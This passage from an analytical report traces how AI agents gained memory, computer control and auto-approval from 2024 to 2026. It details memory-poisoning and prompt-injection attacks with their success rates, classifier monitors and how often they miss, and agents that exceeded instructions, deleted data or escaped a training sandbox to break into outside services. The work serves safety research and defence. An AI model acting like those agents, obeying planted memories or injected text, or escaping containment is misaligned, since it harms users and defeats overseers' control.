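The attack succeeds only if the assistant saves the false memory, the memory comes up in a later conversation, and the model then acts on it. For the first stage, the researchers created 700 pairs of a document and a false memory, using 15 kinds of document, including news articles, legal filings and code. In 500 pairs the false memory was meant to change how the assistant talked or what it treated as true about the user, and in the other 200 it was meant to change what an agent did. The researchers used language models to refine the wording of the attack, so the results describe attacks by a determined attacker.

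GPT-5.5 saved the false memory up to 99.8% of the time, and Kimi-K2.6, an open-weight Chinese model, 95%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so for only 15 of the 200 agent-related pairs. An attack can work only if the model first saves the false memory, so at most 7.5% of those attacks on Claude could have succeeded.

Pulipaka and colleagues tested the later stages separately, using 400 of the false memories in new conversations without the original document. They ran the agent tasks in a simulated environment built with OpenClaw. When the assistant retrieved a false memory, it took the attacker's intended action in 60–89% of evaluations, depending on the model. They also tested the stages together on systems in which a separate program manages the memory. The attack changed the assistant's conversation in 41–74% of these evaluations. When the task was close to the planted goal, it changed an agent's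 actions in up to 66% of evaluations. Some defences reduced the number of false memories saved, but they worked unevenly across models and against attackers who adapted.

These figures come from simulations, so they don't show how often real users are attacked. The large gap between models suggests that the problem depends heavily on how a developer trains the model and designs its memory. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) supports this. It found that planted memories affected later sessions in both OpenClaw and another agent, Hermes, but that Hermes was much more vulnerable. Hermes has vaguer rules about what to save, and its scaffold automatically adds saved memory to the instructions for every new session. The study concludes that agents which write and retrieve memories more freely are easier to poison. Two agents are weak evidence for a general rule, but if it holds, moving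 from notes saved on request to automatic memory makes agents less secure.

Yang and colleagues compared five memory systems more directly. They gave agents 155 sequences of tasks involving office work, travel, banking and the messaging service Slack. The malicious text appeared once, in the result of a tool call, and the researchers observed the agent's behavior in later sessions. In 31 of the sequences, they first filled the memory with an average of 48 harmless conversations. All five systems were susceptible, though to very different degrees. Tailoring the attack to each memory system raised its success by roughly 2% to 31%.

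### Reading and correcting what a system remembers

People can read stored notes, which is a major advantage over a model's weights. A user can delete a false entry or erase the whole collection. Claude now keeps its memories in short files, organized by topic, that the user can open and edit. These are easier to check than its earlier design, a single summary that a background process rewrote every day. If an agent's long-term goals exist only in such files, a person can inspect them, which nobody can yet do reliably with goals a model learned in training.

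ChatGPT has moved in the other direction, from showing an explicit list of saved notes to showing a summary that OpenAI says may omit details ChatGPT remembers. Some users can switch back to the list. ChatGPT can also show the sources it used for an answer, but not necessarily all of them. Deleting a conversation doesn't necessarily remove what ChatGPT or Claude saved from it, so a user who deletes a suspicious chat may leave a planted entry behind.

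Even a complete list wouldn't reveal every problem. *MemPoison* (2026) found that defences which check entries as the system saves them are much less effective against anything subtler than a plainly corrupted entry. According to Yang and colleagues, the entries that get through include some that are harmful only in combination or when a later event triggers them. Someone reading the list one entry at a time could easily miss those too. Yang and colleagues also distinguish planted entries that stay in place from those that spread, for example when an agent acts on an entry and then saves a record of what it did. Deleting the original entry would leave those records in place.

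The most reliable precaution is to keep memory out of a task. Claude users can turn it off for a single chat or Cowork task, but only before sending the first message.

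## Computer and browser control, 2024–2026

A plugin or an MCP server lets a model do only what somebody has written software for. Computer use removes this limit by having the model operate ordinary programs through the screen, mouse and keyboard. Anthropic began offering it to developers in October 2024. By November 2026 Google's Gemini could operate the applications on a subscriber's own Mac.

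### Screenshots, coordinates and clicks

The scaffold for computer use gives the model a few very general commands, such as moving the pointer, clicking and typing. Suppose a user wants a web form filled in:

1. The scaffold takes a screenshot and sends it to the model with the user's request.
2. The model finds the first box on the form and writes a call that gives an action and a position, perhaps a click 640 pixels from the left edge and 412 from the top.
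3. The scaffold moves the pointer there and clicks.
4. The scaffold takes a new screenshot, which shows whether the click worked, and the model chooses its next action.

The loop repeats until the model finishes the task. Anthropic's *Developing a computer use model* describes accurate pixel-counting as critical, because a model without that skill has difficulty directing a mouse. The model receives a series of screenshots, so it can miss a notification that appears and disappears between two of them.

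In a demonstration from Anthropic's *Model Card Addendum*, Claude had to copy company details from a spreadsheet into a form. The spreadsheet had no email addresses, so Claude opened a search portal in another tab, looked up the company and went back to complete the form. The task needed no connector for the spreadsheet, portal or form.

The owner of an API can leave dangerous requests out of it, but a model that operates a computer through its screen can do whatever the user's account permits. OpenAI's 2023 browser could not submit forms, whereas a model that controls a mouse can submit one by clicking. Developers therefore have to set limits by choosing which machine the model operates, which accounts it can use, which sites to block and when it must ask before acting.

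### Anthropic's first release

Anthropic released computer use with an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 22 October 2024, as a public beta for developers. They accessed it through an API and supplied the computer themselves. Anthropic's *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024) named Asana, Canva, DoorDash and Replit among the companies already trying it. Replit was using it to evaluate apps while its own agent built them.

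Anthropic had trained Claude on a few simple programs, such as a calculator and a text editor, and for safety reasons gave it no internet access during this training. The researchers were surprised by how quickly the skill carried over to other software. Claude would also retry a task when it hit an obstacle, but it was slow and made odd mistakes. While Anthropic was filming its demonstrations, Claude accidentally stopped a long screen recording and lost all the footage. Another time, it left a coding task to look at photos of Yellowstone National Park.

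Anthropic's red-teamers identified several ways to abuse the feature, including creating accounts in bulk, distributing content at scale and getting past age checks. They considered none of these imminent. With a US election two weeks away, Anthropic monitored election-related requests and set up systems for "nudging" Claude away from posting on social media, registering web domains and interacting with government websites. Nudging doesn't block the model's access to a site.

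Most of the stricter precautions were advice that developers could ignore, like OpenAI's advice on function calling. Anthropic recommended that developers run Claude in a dedicated virtual machine (a simulated computer kept apart from the real one), limit its access to sensitive data, allow only the web domains it needed, and keep a person involved in sensitive tasks.

### The case for releasing it early

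Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy assigns models to AI Safety Levels, which require stronger precautions as models become more dangerous. Anthropic judged that the new Claude, including its computer use, still belonged at the second level, ASL-2, and so needed no safeguards beyond the company's existing ones.

Anthropic argued that computer use mainly makes it easier for a model to apply skills it already has, so if those skills can't cause a catastrophe, adding a mouse and keyboard should not change that. Future models that need level 3 or 4 safeguards will present catastrophic risks, which computer use might make worse. Anthropic therefore thought it better to release computer use early and work on its safety problems while the stakes were low than to add it for the first time to a much more dangerous model.

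In the model card addendum, Anthropic defended the first step by addressing three areas of risk. In biology, chemistry and related fields, it thought computer use was unlikely to add much extreme risk unless the model also had the necessary knowledge and skills. In cybersecurity, it thought computer use might help novices run attack scripts by clicking on things, but that people who need that much help probably lack the knowledge to pose an extreme threat. For autonomy, Anthropic was watching the model's software engineering skills, which don't depend much on seeing a screen.

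In the terms of the affordance condition, Anthropic widened A while I was low and A₀ was presumably far away. That seems reasonable for the 2024 model, which failed most of the computer tasks in Anthropic's tests. The argument is weaker where it compares adding computer use now with adding it later, because it leaves out the option of never giving it to a dangerous model. It also includes no plan for withdrawing the feature if A₀ falls as models improve.

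Nine months later, OpenAI released a computer-using agent that it treated as highly capable in biology, the combination Anthropic had wanted to prepare for.

### Scores on OSWorld

Anthropic tested Claude on OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks in web and desktop applications, some involving several programs. Each task has a prepared starting state and a script that checks the result. Claude completed 14.9% of the tasks, about twice as many as the next-best system that worked from screenshots alone. People complete about 72%.

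That result came from runs of at most 15 steps. When Anthropic allowed 50 steps and improved the prompt, the same model scored 22%, but its score on workflows that spanned several applications rose only from 7.9% to 10.9%. In January 2025, OpenAI reported 38.1% for its Computer-Using Agent, the model behind its first computer-use product.

Claude's score rose seven points without any new training, which shows how much scores depend on test conditions. OSWorld can also supply a text description of the screen, but Anthropic chose not to use it. Two scores on the same tasks may therefore differ because of the step limit, the prompt or the input.

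Comparisons across versions of the benchmark are even less reliable. OSWorld-Verified is a corrected version of the original, and OSWorld 2.0 is a later one. Rewriting an ambiguous instruction or repairing a faulty checking script changes which attempts pass, and replacing tasks changes how hard the test is. A model could score ten points higher on one version than on another without having improved. The human score of 72% is also for the original tasks, so a higher score on a different version doesn't by itself show that a model outperforms people.

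### Five products and their terms at launch

The products that followed Anthropic's developer beta were for ordinary subscribers and gave models steadily more access to users' own files and accounts.

| Product | Whose machine | Accounts it can reach | What needs approval | Who had access at launch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Operator, January 2025 | A remote browser run by OpenAI | Those the user logs into there | Orders, emails and other significant actions | Pro subscribers in the US |
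| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | A remote browser and command line run by OpenAI | The same, plus connected services such as Google Drive | An expanded version of Operator's controls | Pro, Plus and Team subscribers |
| Claude in Chrome, August 2025 | The user's own browser | Those the user is logged into, except on blocked sites | Publishing, purchases, sharing personal data | 1,000 Max subscribers |
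| Agent mode in ChatGPT Atlas, October 2025 | OpenAI's browser on the user's Mac | Those the user is logged into, unless the user chooses logged-out mode | Many important actions | Plus, Pro and Business subscribers |
| Gemini for Mac, November 2026 | The user's own Mac | Those in the apps and web services the user lets it use | "Key actions", including logins and payments | Adult subscribers to Google's paid AI plans in the US |

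### Operator and ChatGPT agent

OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025) presented Operator as an agent for errands such as ordering groceries. It worked in a remote browser, so it did not need access to the user's computer. When a website required a password or card number, Operator prompted the user to take over, and OpenAI collected no screenshots of what the user typed. OpenAI was also working with the City of Stockton to help residents enrol in public services, three months after Anthropic had steered Claude away from government websites.

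OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) describes a test in which the model was given 100 typical requests without safeguards. The model made 13 errors, eight of them easy to reverse. The other five were an email to the wrong person, two bulk removals of email labels, a wrongly dated reminder to take medication and a wrong food order. OpenAI estimated that asking users for confirmation cut the risk from such mistakes by about 90%.

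OpenAI trained Operator to decide when to ask the user for confirmation, and in a test with 607 tasks, it asked 92% of the time when it should have. In the other 8% of cases, it could act without the user's approval. Watch mode was a firmer control, in which the software paused Operator on email and other sensitive sites whenever the user became inactive or left the page. OpenAI also trained Operator to decline some tasks, including banking transactions and stock trades, and it declined 94% of them in a test.

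OpenAI rated Operator "Low" for biological risk and for autonomy, partly because the model read screens badly. It logged in to a DNA supplier's website and reached the upload page in all ten attempts, but it misread long genetic sequences. It made similar mistakes when it tried to read passwords for online services and Bitcoin addresses off the screen instead of copying and pasting them. A better model would probably not have this weakness.

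In May 2025, OpenAI replaced the GPT-4o-based model behind Operator with a version of o3, its newer reasoning model. It kept the same layers of protection, including confirmations, watch mode and refusal of the riskiest tasks (OpenAI, 2025).

Two months later OpenAI merged Operator into ChatGPT agent. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes an agent that combines Operator's browser, the report-writing abilities of an earlier product called deep research, a command line with limited network access, and connections to services such as Google Drive. One agent could now read a user's documents, run code on them and fill in a web form with the result.

 

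OpenAI treated the new agent as "High" capability in biology and chemistry as a precaution. According to Semafor's *OpenAI warns its latest model raises bioterror risk* (2025), OpenAI said the model could "meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm". That concern was mainly about what the model knew, and OpenAI later treated its GPT-5 reasoning model the same way. VentureBeat reported that OpenAI also launched the agent without memory because red-teamers had shown that attackers could use memory to leak data a little at a time.

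### Agents in the user's own browser

An agent in the user's own browser can use every account that is already logged in, without needing a password, while a remote browser starts with no accounts logged in.

In August 2025, Anthropic began piloting an extension that let Claude use Google's Chrome browser. In *Piloting Claude in Chrome*, Anthropic called AI that uses browsers "inevitable" because so much work happens there, and said that the arrival of competing agents made work on the safety of such AI urgent. Anthropic blocked Claude from several categories of website, including financial services, adult content and pirated material. Users could also grant or revoke access site by site. In an experimental autonomous mode, Claude asked for approval less often, though some safeguards remained for very sensitive actions.

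Anthropic opened the Claude in Chrome extension to all Max subscribers in November 2025 and to its other paid plans in December. In 2026, Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* announced that the extension was out of beta and that Claude could now act without approval for each step, after an automated check of each action.

OpenAI launched its own browser, ChatGPT Atlas, for the Mac on 21 October 2025. Built In's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Atlas Web Browser* (2025) reported that paying subscribers could use ChatGPT's agent mode inside it. OpenAI said that the agent could not run code in the browser, download files, install extensions or access other apps and files on the computer. The agent also paused on sensitive sites, such as bank websites, to make sure the user was watching. According to a passage Willison quoted, it also could not use saved passwords, autofill data or ChatGPT's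 memories.

These limits kept the agent inside the browser, but someone who does their email, banking and shopping online has most of their important accounts there.

### Gemini on the Mac

Google had earlier offered computer use to developers. Google's *Introducing the Gemini 2.5 Computer Use model* said developers could stop the model from automatically completing risky actions, such as bypassing a CAPTCHA or controlling a medical device. A comment in Google's sample code tells developers to use a sandbox in production.

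Google's consumer Gemini app for Mac gained access to users' computers in stages. It launched in April 2026 as mostly a chat window, according to TechRadar's *Google is bringing Gemini to Mac*. On 1 July Google added Spark, an agent that could sort and read local files, but only in folders the user had linked, as MacRumors' *Google Gemini Spark Comes to Mac With Local File Automation* (2026) reported. Computer use followed on 19 November, and Appleosophy's *Gemini app on Mac gains support for computer use* (2026) reports that it lets Gemini click, type and scroll, which Spark could not do.

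Google's *Let Gemini tackle repetitive chores on your Mac* suggests using Gemini to edit batches of photos, copy measurements from documents into shipping forms, or prepare items for sale online. Gemini works in a background window, so the user can do other things while a live preview shows what it is doing. The user chooses which apps it may use and can pause it at any time. It stops for logins, payments and sensitive actions, according to Appleosophy's *Google’s Gemini App for Mac Can Now Control Desktop Apps*.

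TechRadar's *Google Gemini can now take control of your Mac* reported that Gemini also makes a temporary copy of every file it handles and deletes the copy when the user starts a new task or after 24 hours. The copy could help a user who noticed in time that Gemini had damaged a file, but not one whose file Gemini had sent to the wrong person. The background window also has a drawback, because a user who is busy with other work is less likely to watch the preview.

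### How often prompt injections succeed

An agent that reads web pages and can act on the user's accounts is an obvious target for prompt injection. In one of Anthropic's tests, an early version of Claude in Chrome read an email claiming that the user's messages had to be deleted for security reasons, and deleted them without asking.

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published success rates for such attacks. The table gives the share of attacks that worked, so lower is better.

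| Test | System | Before safeguards | After safeguards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 31 scenarios that had worked on earlier versions, January 2025 | Operator | 62% | 23% |
| 123 cases in 29 scenarios, August 2025 | Claude in Chrome | 23.6% | 11.2% |
| Stronger attacks from professional red-teamers, 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 17.6% | 16.7% |
| The same attacks, 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 3.8% | 0% |

The rows for different tests are not comparable. OpenAI chose scenarios that had already fooled its models, which raised the rates, and said only one of the remaining successes was truly concerning. Its figures also leave out a separate monitor that paused Operator when the screen seemed to contain an attack. The monitor caught 76 of the 77 attempts and wrongly flagged 46 of 13,704 harmless screens. Anthropic ran its August 2025 tests in autonomous mode, without the user approvals that most people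 in the pilot would have had.

Willison (2025) called 11.2% "a catastrophic failure rate" and doubted that such an agent should be released without completely reliable protection. Anthropic agreed that the rate needed to be much closer to zero before a wider release.

In November 2025, Anthropic's *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use* reported a much lower attack success rate of about 1% for Claude Opus 4.5 with new safeguards. The test used a program that tried and combined known attack techniques, with 100 attempts in each environment. Anthropic said that 1% was still a meaningful risk, and made the extension available to all Max subscribers. A later Anthropic help page claims a rate of less than 0.08% for Opus 4.8 on a test that also combines known techniques.

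These figures depend heavily on the attacks used, as the 2026 results show. Anthropic's newer models resisted every attack in an older test, so the company replaced it with stronger attacks collected from professionals. Opus 4.5, which had failed about 1% of the time in November, failed 16.7% of the time against the new attacks, even with the best safeguards available that month. The two tests differed in other ways too, but people who relied on the November figure probably had less protection against a skilled attacker than it suggested.

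Opus 5 did much better on the harder test, and most of its improvement over Opus 4.5 came from the model itself rather than from Anthropic's outside checks. With those checks, no attack succeeded against Opus 5, and 0.3% succeeded against Claude Fable 5. Anthropic reviewed the successful attacks and described them all as low in severity. But at a 0.3% success rate, an attack on a page read by 1,000 agents would hijack about three of them. Opus 5's rate could also rise when attackers find new methods, as Opus 4.5's did.

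### Which limits lasted

The most durable restriction has been the requirement that users confirm important actions. OpenAI kept it from Operator through Atlas, and Google adopted it for the Mac. Anthropic has moved furthest from it by letting an automated check approve most actions in Chrome unless the user turns this off. OpenAI also kept its requirement that users watch the agent on sensitive sites at each launch.

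Developers gradually removed the separation between the agent and the user's computer. Operator worked in a remote browser, Claude in Chrome and Atlas worked in a browser on the user's machine, and Gemini also works in the user's other applications. Google released a feature that could operate whole apps less than five months after it introduced the restriction to linked folders.

Some limits disappeared without an announcement explaining why. OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent without memory, but the AI Agent Index's later profile, *ChatGPT Agent*, lists access to chat history and stored memories. In 2024, Anthropic nudged Claude away from posting on social media, but the 2025 Chrome pilot allowed it to publish content if the user approved. Anthropic's 2026 announcement of the general release does not mention the blocked website categories, so it is unclear whether they remain blocked.

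An OpenAI help page for Atlas repeats the launch announcement's bans on running code, downloading files and accessing other apps, but they apply only to that browser. TechRadar reported that by November, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic all offered control of a Mac similar to Gemini's. Deutscher (2026) noted in *Google adds computer use capabilities to Gemini’s Mac app* that Meta's and OpenAI's agents could also keep working on a cloud computer while the user's own was offline.

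The maker of the operating system could also impose limits. According to *Google Gemini poate controla aplicaţiile de pe Mac*, an article in the Romanian regional newspaper Monitorul de Galati, Apple is preparing to change the rules for Full Disk Access, the permission that lets an app read everything on a Mac's disk, partly because of the risks from AI agents. The new rules would apply to any agent that needs this permission, whichever company developed it.

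## From approving each action to automatic approval

A user can make an agent more autonomous without giving it new tools. When Claude Code launched in February 2025, it could edit files and run commands on its user's computer, but it usually had to ask first. Turning off the permission prompts let the same model use the same tools on the same files without waiting for approval.

### Prompts, allow rules and bypass mode

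According to *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), Claude Code prompted users for approval before changing files, running commands, or reading files outside the folder where it started.

Users could reduce the number of prompts in several ways. One setting let Claude edit files in the project without asking. Users could also write allow rules, which approve matching commands in advance. A rule for "npm test" only lets Claude run the project's tests, but a rule for every command that starts with "python" lets it do almost anything, because it can write and run its own Python programs. Users could also start Claude Code with the flag "--dangerously-skip-permissions", which turns on bypass mode and removes nearly all prompts.

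According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 49.5% of active command-line users had written an allow rule for shell commands by June 2026. Anthropic found that 5% allowed every shell command and another 43% had broad rules like the Python one. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode.

### Why people stop reading prompts

Suppose Claude edits 12 files and runs 18 commands in an hour-long task, and the user gets an approval prompt for each of these 30 actions. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. Twenty such tasks would produce 600 prompts, and reading each for 20 seconds would take 3 hours and 20 minutes a week.

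If one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, this user sees a dangerous one about every 12 days. Someone who approves everything without reading it makes the right choice 99.9% of the time, so they learn that reading is a waste of time, a pattern called approval fatigue. These numbers are illustrative apart from the 20 hours, but Anthropic says the prompts require developers to make dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day.

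Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and by August 2026 the company put the figure at 97%. Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. Anthropic points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes but only 3% of permission requests, which suggests they read plans more closely. But people can also reject a safe plan because they don't like it.

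An experiment commissioned by Anthropic gives more direct evidence. A research company had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The user in the example would reach 50 prompts during the second task.

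The testers knew someone was evaluating them, but not what the test measured. They also worked in a test environment rather than on their own projects, so they had little to lose. People protecting their own company's database are probably more careful, but they would have to be much more careful for the prompts to protect it reliably.

### Anthropic's study of February 2026

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reported that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. A month after the paper, Anthropic released an automatic alternative to approving each action.

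Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it finishes, it asks a question, or the user stops it.

The median turn stayed at around 45 seconds, but the longest turns grew. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in 1,000 exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in autumn 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. It then fell somewhat, and Anthropic suggested this was because the number of users had doubled and people had returned from holiday projects to more narrowly defined work. Latent Space's *Anthropic's Agent Autonomy study* describes a rebound after the release of Claude Opus 4.6.

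The longest turns lengthened smoothly across model releases, which Anthropic took as a sign that better models were not the only cause. Users may also have come to trust Claude more and given it more ambitious tasks.

The figures on experience don't necessarily show that individuals changed their habits. The auto-approval data cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time of the study had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have been more willing to skip approvals from the start.

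Anthropic also examined 998,481 tool calls made through its public API, where customers build their own agents. It used Claude to label each call:

- 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a human approval requirement.
- 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way.
- 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. That is still about 8,000 actions in the sample.

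These labels could overstate or understate human involvement. When Anthropic checked Claude's work, Claude had sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so the company treats its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds. But a customer may also review an agent's work outside the API, where Anthropic can't see it. Some of the riskiest calls were probably security tests rather than real actions. The study also covers only Anthropic's models, and people may use other companies' agents differently.

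### Whether oversight declined or changed form

Anthropic believes experienced users switched from approving each action to monitoring Claude's work. New users who check every action can reject a bad one before it runs, so they rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users let Claude work and step in when something goes wrong. Claude also stops on its own to ask questions, more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

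The same data also support a less reassuring interpretation. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* concluded that experienced users grant more freedom without intervening much more often. Even they leave about 91% of turns uninterrupted. The most common reason for interrupting was to give Claude missing technical information or correct it (32%). Another 17% of interruptions happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Preventing a dangerous action isn't among the five most common reasons, although some of the corrections may have prevented one.

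Human involvement was also lower for complex tasks, where it might matter more. On the API, 87% of tool calls for the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% for the most complex. Anthropic explains that approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows.

The study measures how often people interrupt, not how often they stop a harmful action in time, so it can't settle the question. Monitoring is a weaker restriction than approval even when people do it well. An approval prompt holds a command until someone answers, but an interruption has to arrive before the command finishes, and deleting a folder can take less than a second. Monitoring works best when the user can undo mistakes, as programmers often can.

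Anthropic concluded that regulators should not require people to approve every action, since this would create friction without necessarily making agents safer. The company benefits from that conclusion, but the later experiment with paid testers supports it.

### How auto mode decides

On 24 March 2026 Anthropic released auto mode as a research preview for its Team plan, as Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) announced. In auto mode, a second AI model, the classifier, reviews actions instead of the user:

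1. Claude Code first applies fixed rules. Claude can read and search files without a review, and narrow allow rules still work. Auto mode suspends the broad rules that would let Claude run arbitrary code.
2. Claude can also edit most files in the project without a review, because users can inspect and undo those changes later.
3. Most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go to the classifier. It makes a quick yes-or-no decision and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, it reasons about the action more carefully before making a final decision.
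4. If the classifier blocks the action, Claude looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

For example, a user asked Claude to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on a project), and Claude tried to delete the ones on the shared server. Auto mode would block this because the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer.

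The classifier receives the user's messages and Claude's tool calls, but not Claude's explanations or the results of those calls. Anthropic removed the explanations so that they couldn't lead the classifier to a bad decision. It removed the results because they might contain a prompt injection. A separate check scans the results for hidden instructions and warns Claude if it finds any.

Users can also set limits in conversation. If a user writes "don't push", the classifier blocks attempts to upload code, even if its usual rules would allow them. It can therefore enforce the kind of instruction that Replit's agent ignored when it deleted Jason Lemkin's database. But Anthropic warns in its documentation that the limit can disappear when Claude Code shortens a long conversation, and recommends a written rule for users who need a guarantee.

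The documentation also says auto mode encourages Claude to keep working without asking clarifying questions. In February, Anthropic had described such questions as an important kind of oversight.

### From preview to default

Auto mode became generally available on 10 July 2026. On 14 August Anthropic began making it the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and Team plans. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), it was the default for interactive sessions on every plan by 12 November. Manual approval is still the default for unattended automated runs and for organisations that use Anthropic's settings for the US health privacy law HIPAA. In October Anthropic also announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on Pro, Max and Team plans.

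Anthropic justified auto mode by arguing that it caught more dangerous commands than people did and let Claude work on long tasks without interruption. Users at Team and Enterprise customers that adopted it submitted about 25% more sets of code changes, although early adopters may have differed from other customers in other ways.

Auto mode tightens the approval restriction for people who used bypass mode, because it adds a check, but loosens it for people who read every prompt, because it replaces their judgement with a classifier's. Anthropic called the latter change "arguably a regression". The new default applied automatically only to people who had not chosen another mode, so it mainly affected those who still had manual approval. People who had chosen a different mode got at most a one-time suggestion to switch.

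Anthropic's advice also became less strict. In March it recommended using auto mode in isolated environments. In August it recommended that users personally review high-stakes changes to production systems.

### Published error rates

Most of the published tests come from Anthropic or companies it worked with. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports an early independent test. The table shows how often auto mode failed to stop actions it should have stopped.

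| Test | Who ran it | Missed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 52 real cases in which Claude exceeded its instructions | Anthropic | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | Anthropic | 5.7% |
| 142 unauthorised actions in deliberately ambiguous tasks | Ji and colleagues | 81.0% |
| The dangerous commands shown to 1,053 paid testers | A research company and Anthropic | 11% |
| Artificial attacks, after improvements to auto mode | Apollo Research, with Anthropic | 7% |
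| 72 prompt injection scenarios, ten attempts each | Trajectory Labs, for Anthropic | 0% |

Anthropic's 17% miss rate comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had consented to. Auto mode blocked only 0.4% of harmless actions in a test on 10,000 tool calls from Anthropic's staff.

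Ji and colleagues designed 128 scenarios around common maintenance tasks, such as cancelling a job or restarting a service, and varied how clearly the user specified the target. Figures in BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* imply that 51 of the 142 unauthorised actions never reached the classifier, because earlier rules had already let them through. The classifier missed 70.3% of the rest. The tasks were chosen to be difficult and the test used the March preview, so the overall miss rate of 81% isn't an estimate for ordinary use, but it does show that auto mode can fail badly when the user's instructions are vague.

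The comparison with paid testers favours auto mode most strongly. Of the 1,053 commands, the classifier blocked 800 that the testers approved, and the testers blocked six that the classifier allowed. Adding human review to auto mode would therefore have caught only six more commands. This is weak evidence about careful reviewers, since few of the testers seem to have been careful.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The samples were not random, and users chose their own mode, so differences in their work could explain some of the gap.

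In the Trajectory Labs test, auto mode accounts for little of the 0% attack success rate. Even in bypass mode, the attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models just 0.09% of the time on average, so the models themselves resisted almost all of them. However, Crosley reports in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that attacks Johann Rehberger published on 26 August succeeded against Opus 5 in auto mode in most of a small number of trials.

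Willison (2026) had asked for more independent confirmation the day after Anthropic published its results. He accepted that auto mode was better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but pointed out that it still missed 11% of the dangerous commands. He worried especially about prompt injections that lead an agent to install a malicious package, and didn't see how any version of auto mode could prevent that. He preferred looking for ways to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

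### Codex and the case for combining restrictions

OpenAI's defaults for Codex are closer to what Willison wanted. Codex starts in a sandbox without internet access, which limits the damage that misjudging an action can cause. Claude Code's sandbox is optional, so its default relies more on judging each action correctly.

Codex users can loosen these defaults too. In the Trajectory Labs test, attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 5.83% of the time in Codex's Auto-review mode and 19.03% in its Full Access mode. OpenAI updated Auto-review after the test, so the 5.83% figure may be out of date.

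In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) pointed out that human reviewers and classifiers may not be able to tell what a command does from its text alone. The command "make clean" usually deletes temporary files, but each project defines it separately, and in one of their examples it deletes the source code.

Their system, Caper, runs each command in a container without internet access and records the effects. A language model then compares the effects with the user's request and keeps the changes or undoes them. In tests where ordinary-looking commands triggered hidden damage, harm occurred in 7.8% of tasks with Caper, compared with 35.3–94.1% for six existing systems, including auto mode. Caper blocked 1% of matching harmless tasks. However, the researchers ran auto mode with other companies' models, so the comparison doesn't measure the product that Anthropic's customers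 use.

Caper can't undo a data leak, so its approvals are safe only if the container's internet access stays restricted.

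## OpenAI's return to training without internet access, 2026

In 2026 OpenAI withdrew live internet access from its most advanced models during training. Developers now train agents partly by reinforcement learning on practical tasks, using a browser, a command line or a desktop. If these tools are connected to the outside world, an agent can affect it while still in training. The agent may also be less safe than a finished product. OpenAI notes in *Securing our frontier model training environment* that models in development may not have completed their safety training.

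### The July breach and the first pause

In July 2026, OpenAI was running a cybersecurity test on several models without their usual safeguards because it expected a sandbox to contain them, according to the Indian newspaper Business Standard. The models exploited a software flaw to reach the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that they also broke into four other services, which OpenAI did not name.

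METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated the attack and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack, apparently mainly to find out how the test was scored. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI discovered on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible.

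OpenAI then stopped running its most advanced models on research computers wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, and reviewed other work case by case before it resumed. On 18 August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold.

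The company had another reason to slow down. It had preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, which is above "High" in OpenAI's policy on dangerous capabilities.

OpenAI said its approach relied on monitoring, alignment (making AI systems behave as intended) and security measures. It said the security measures "limit what AI systems can access or affect", which is close to the definition of an affordance restriction. The company redesigned its research network so that one compromised program could not, by itself, give a model unauthorised internet access, and it applied the strictest rules to Astra and other cybersecurity work.

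OpenAI also extended monitoring, which had not previously covered every training run that used tools. It estimated that monitoring required about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models.

### The September incident and the wider pause

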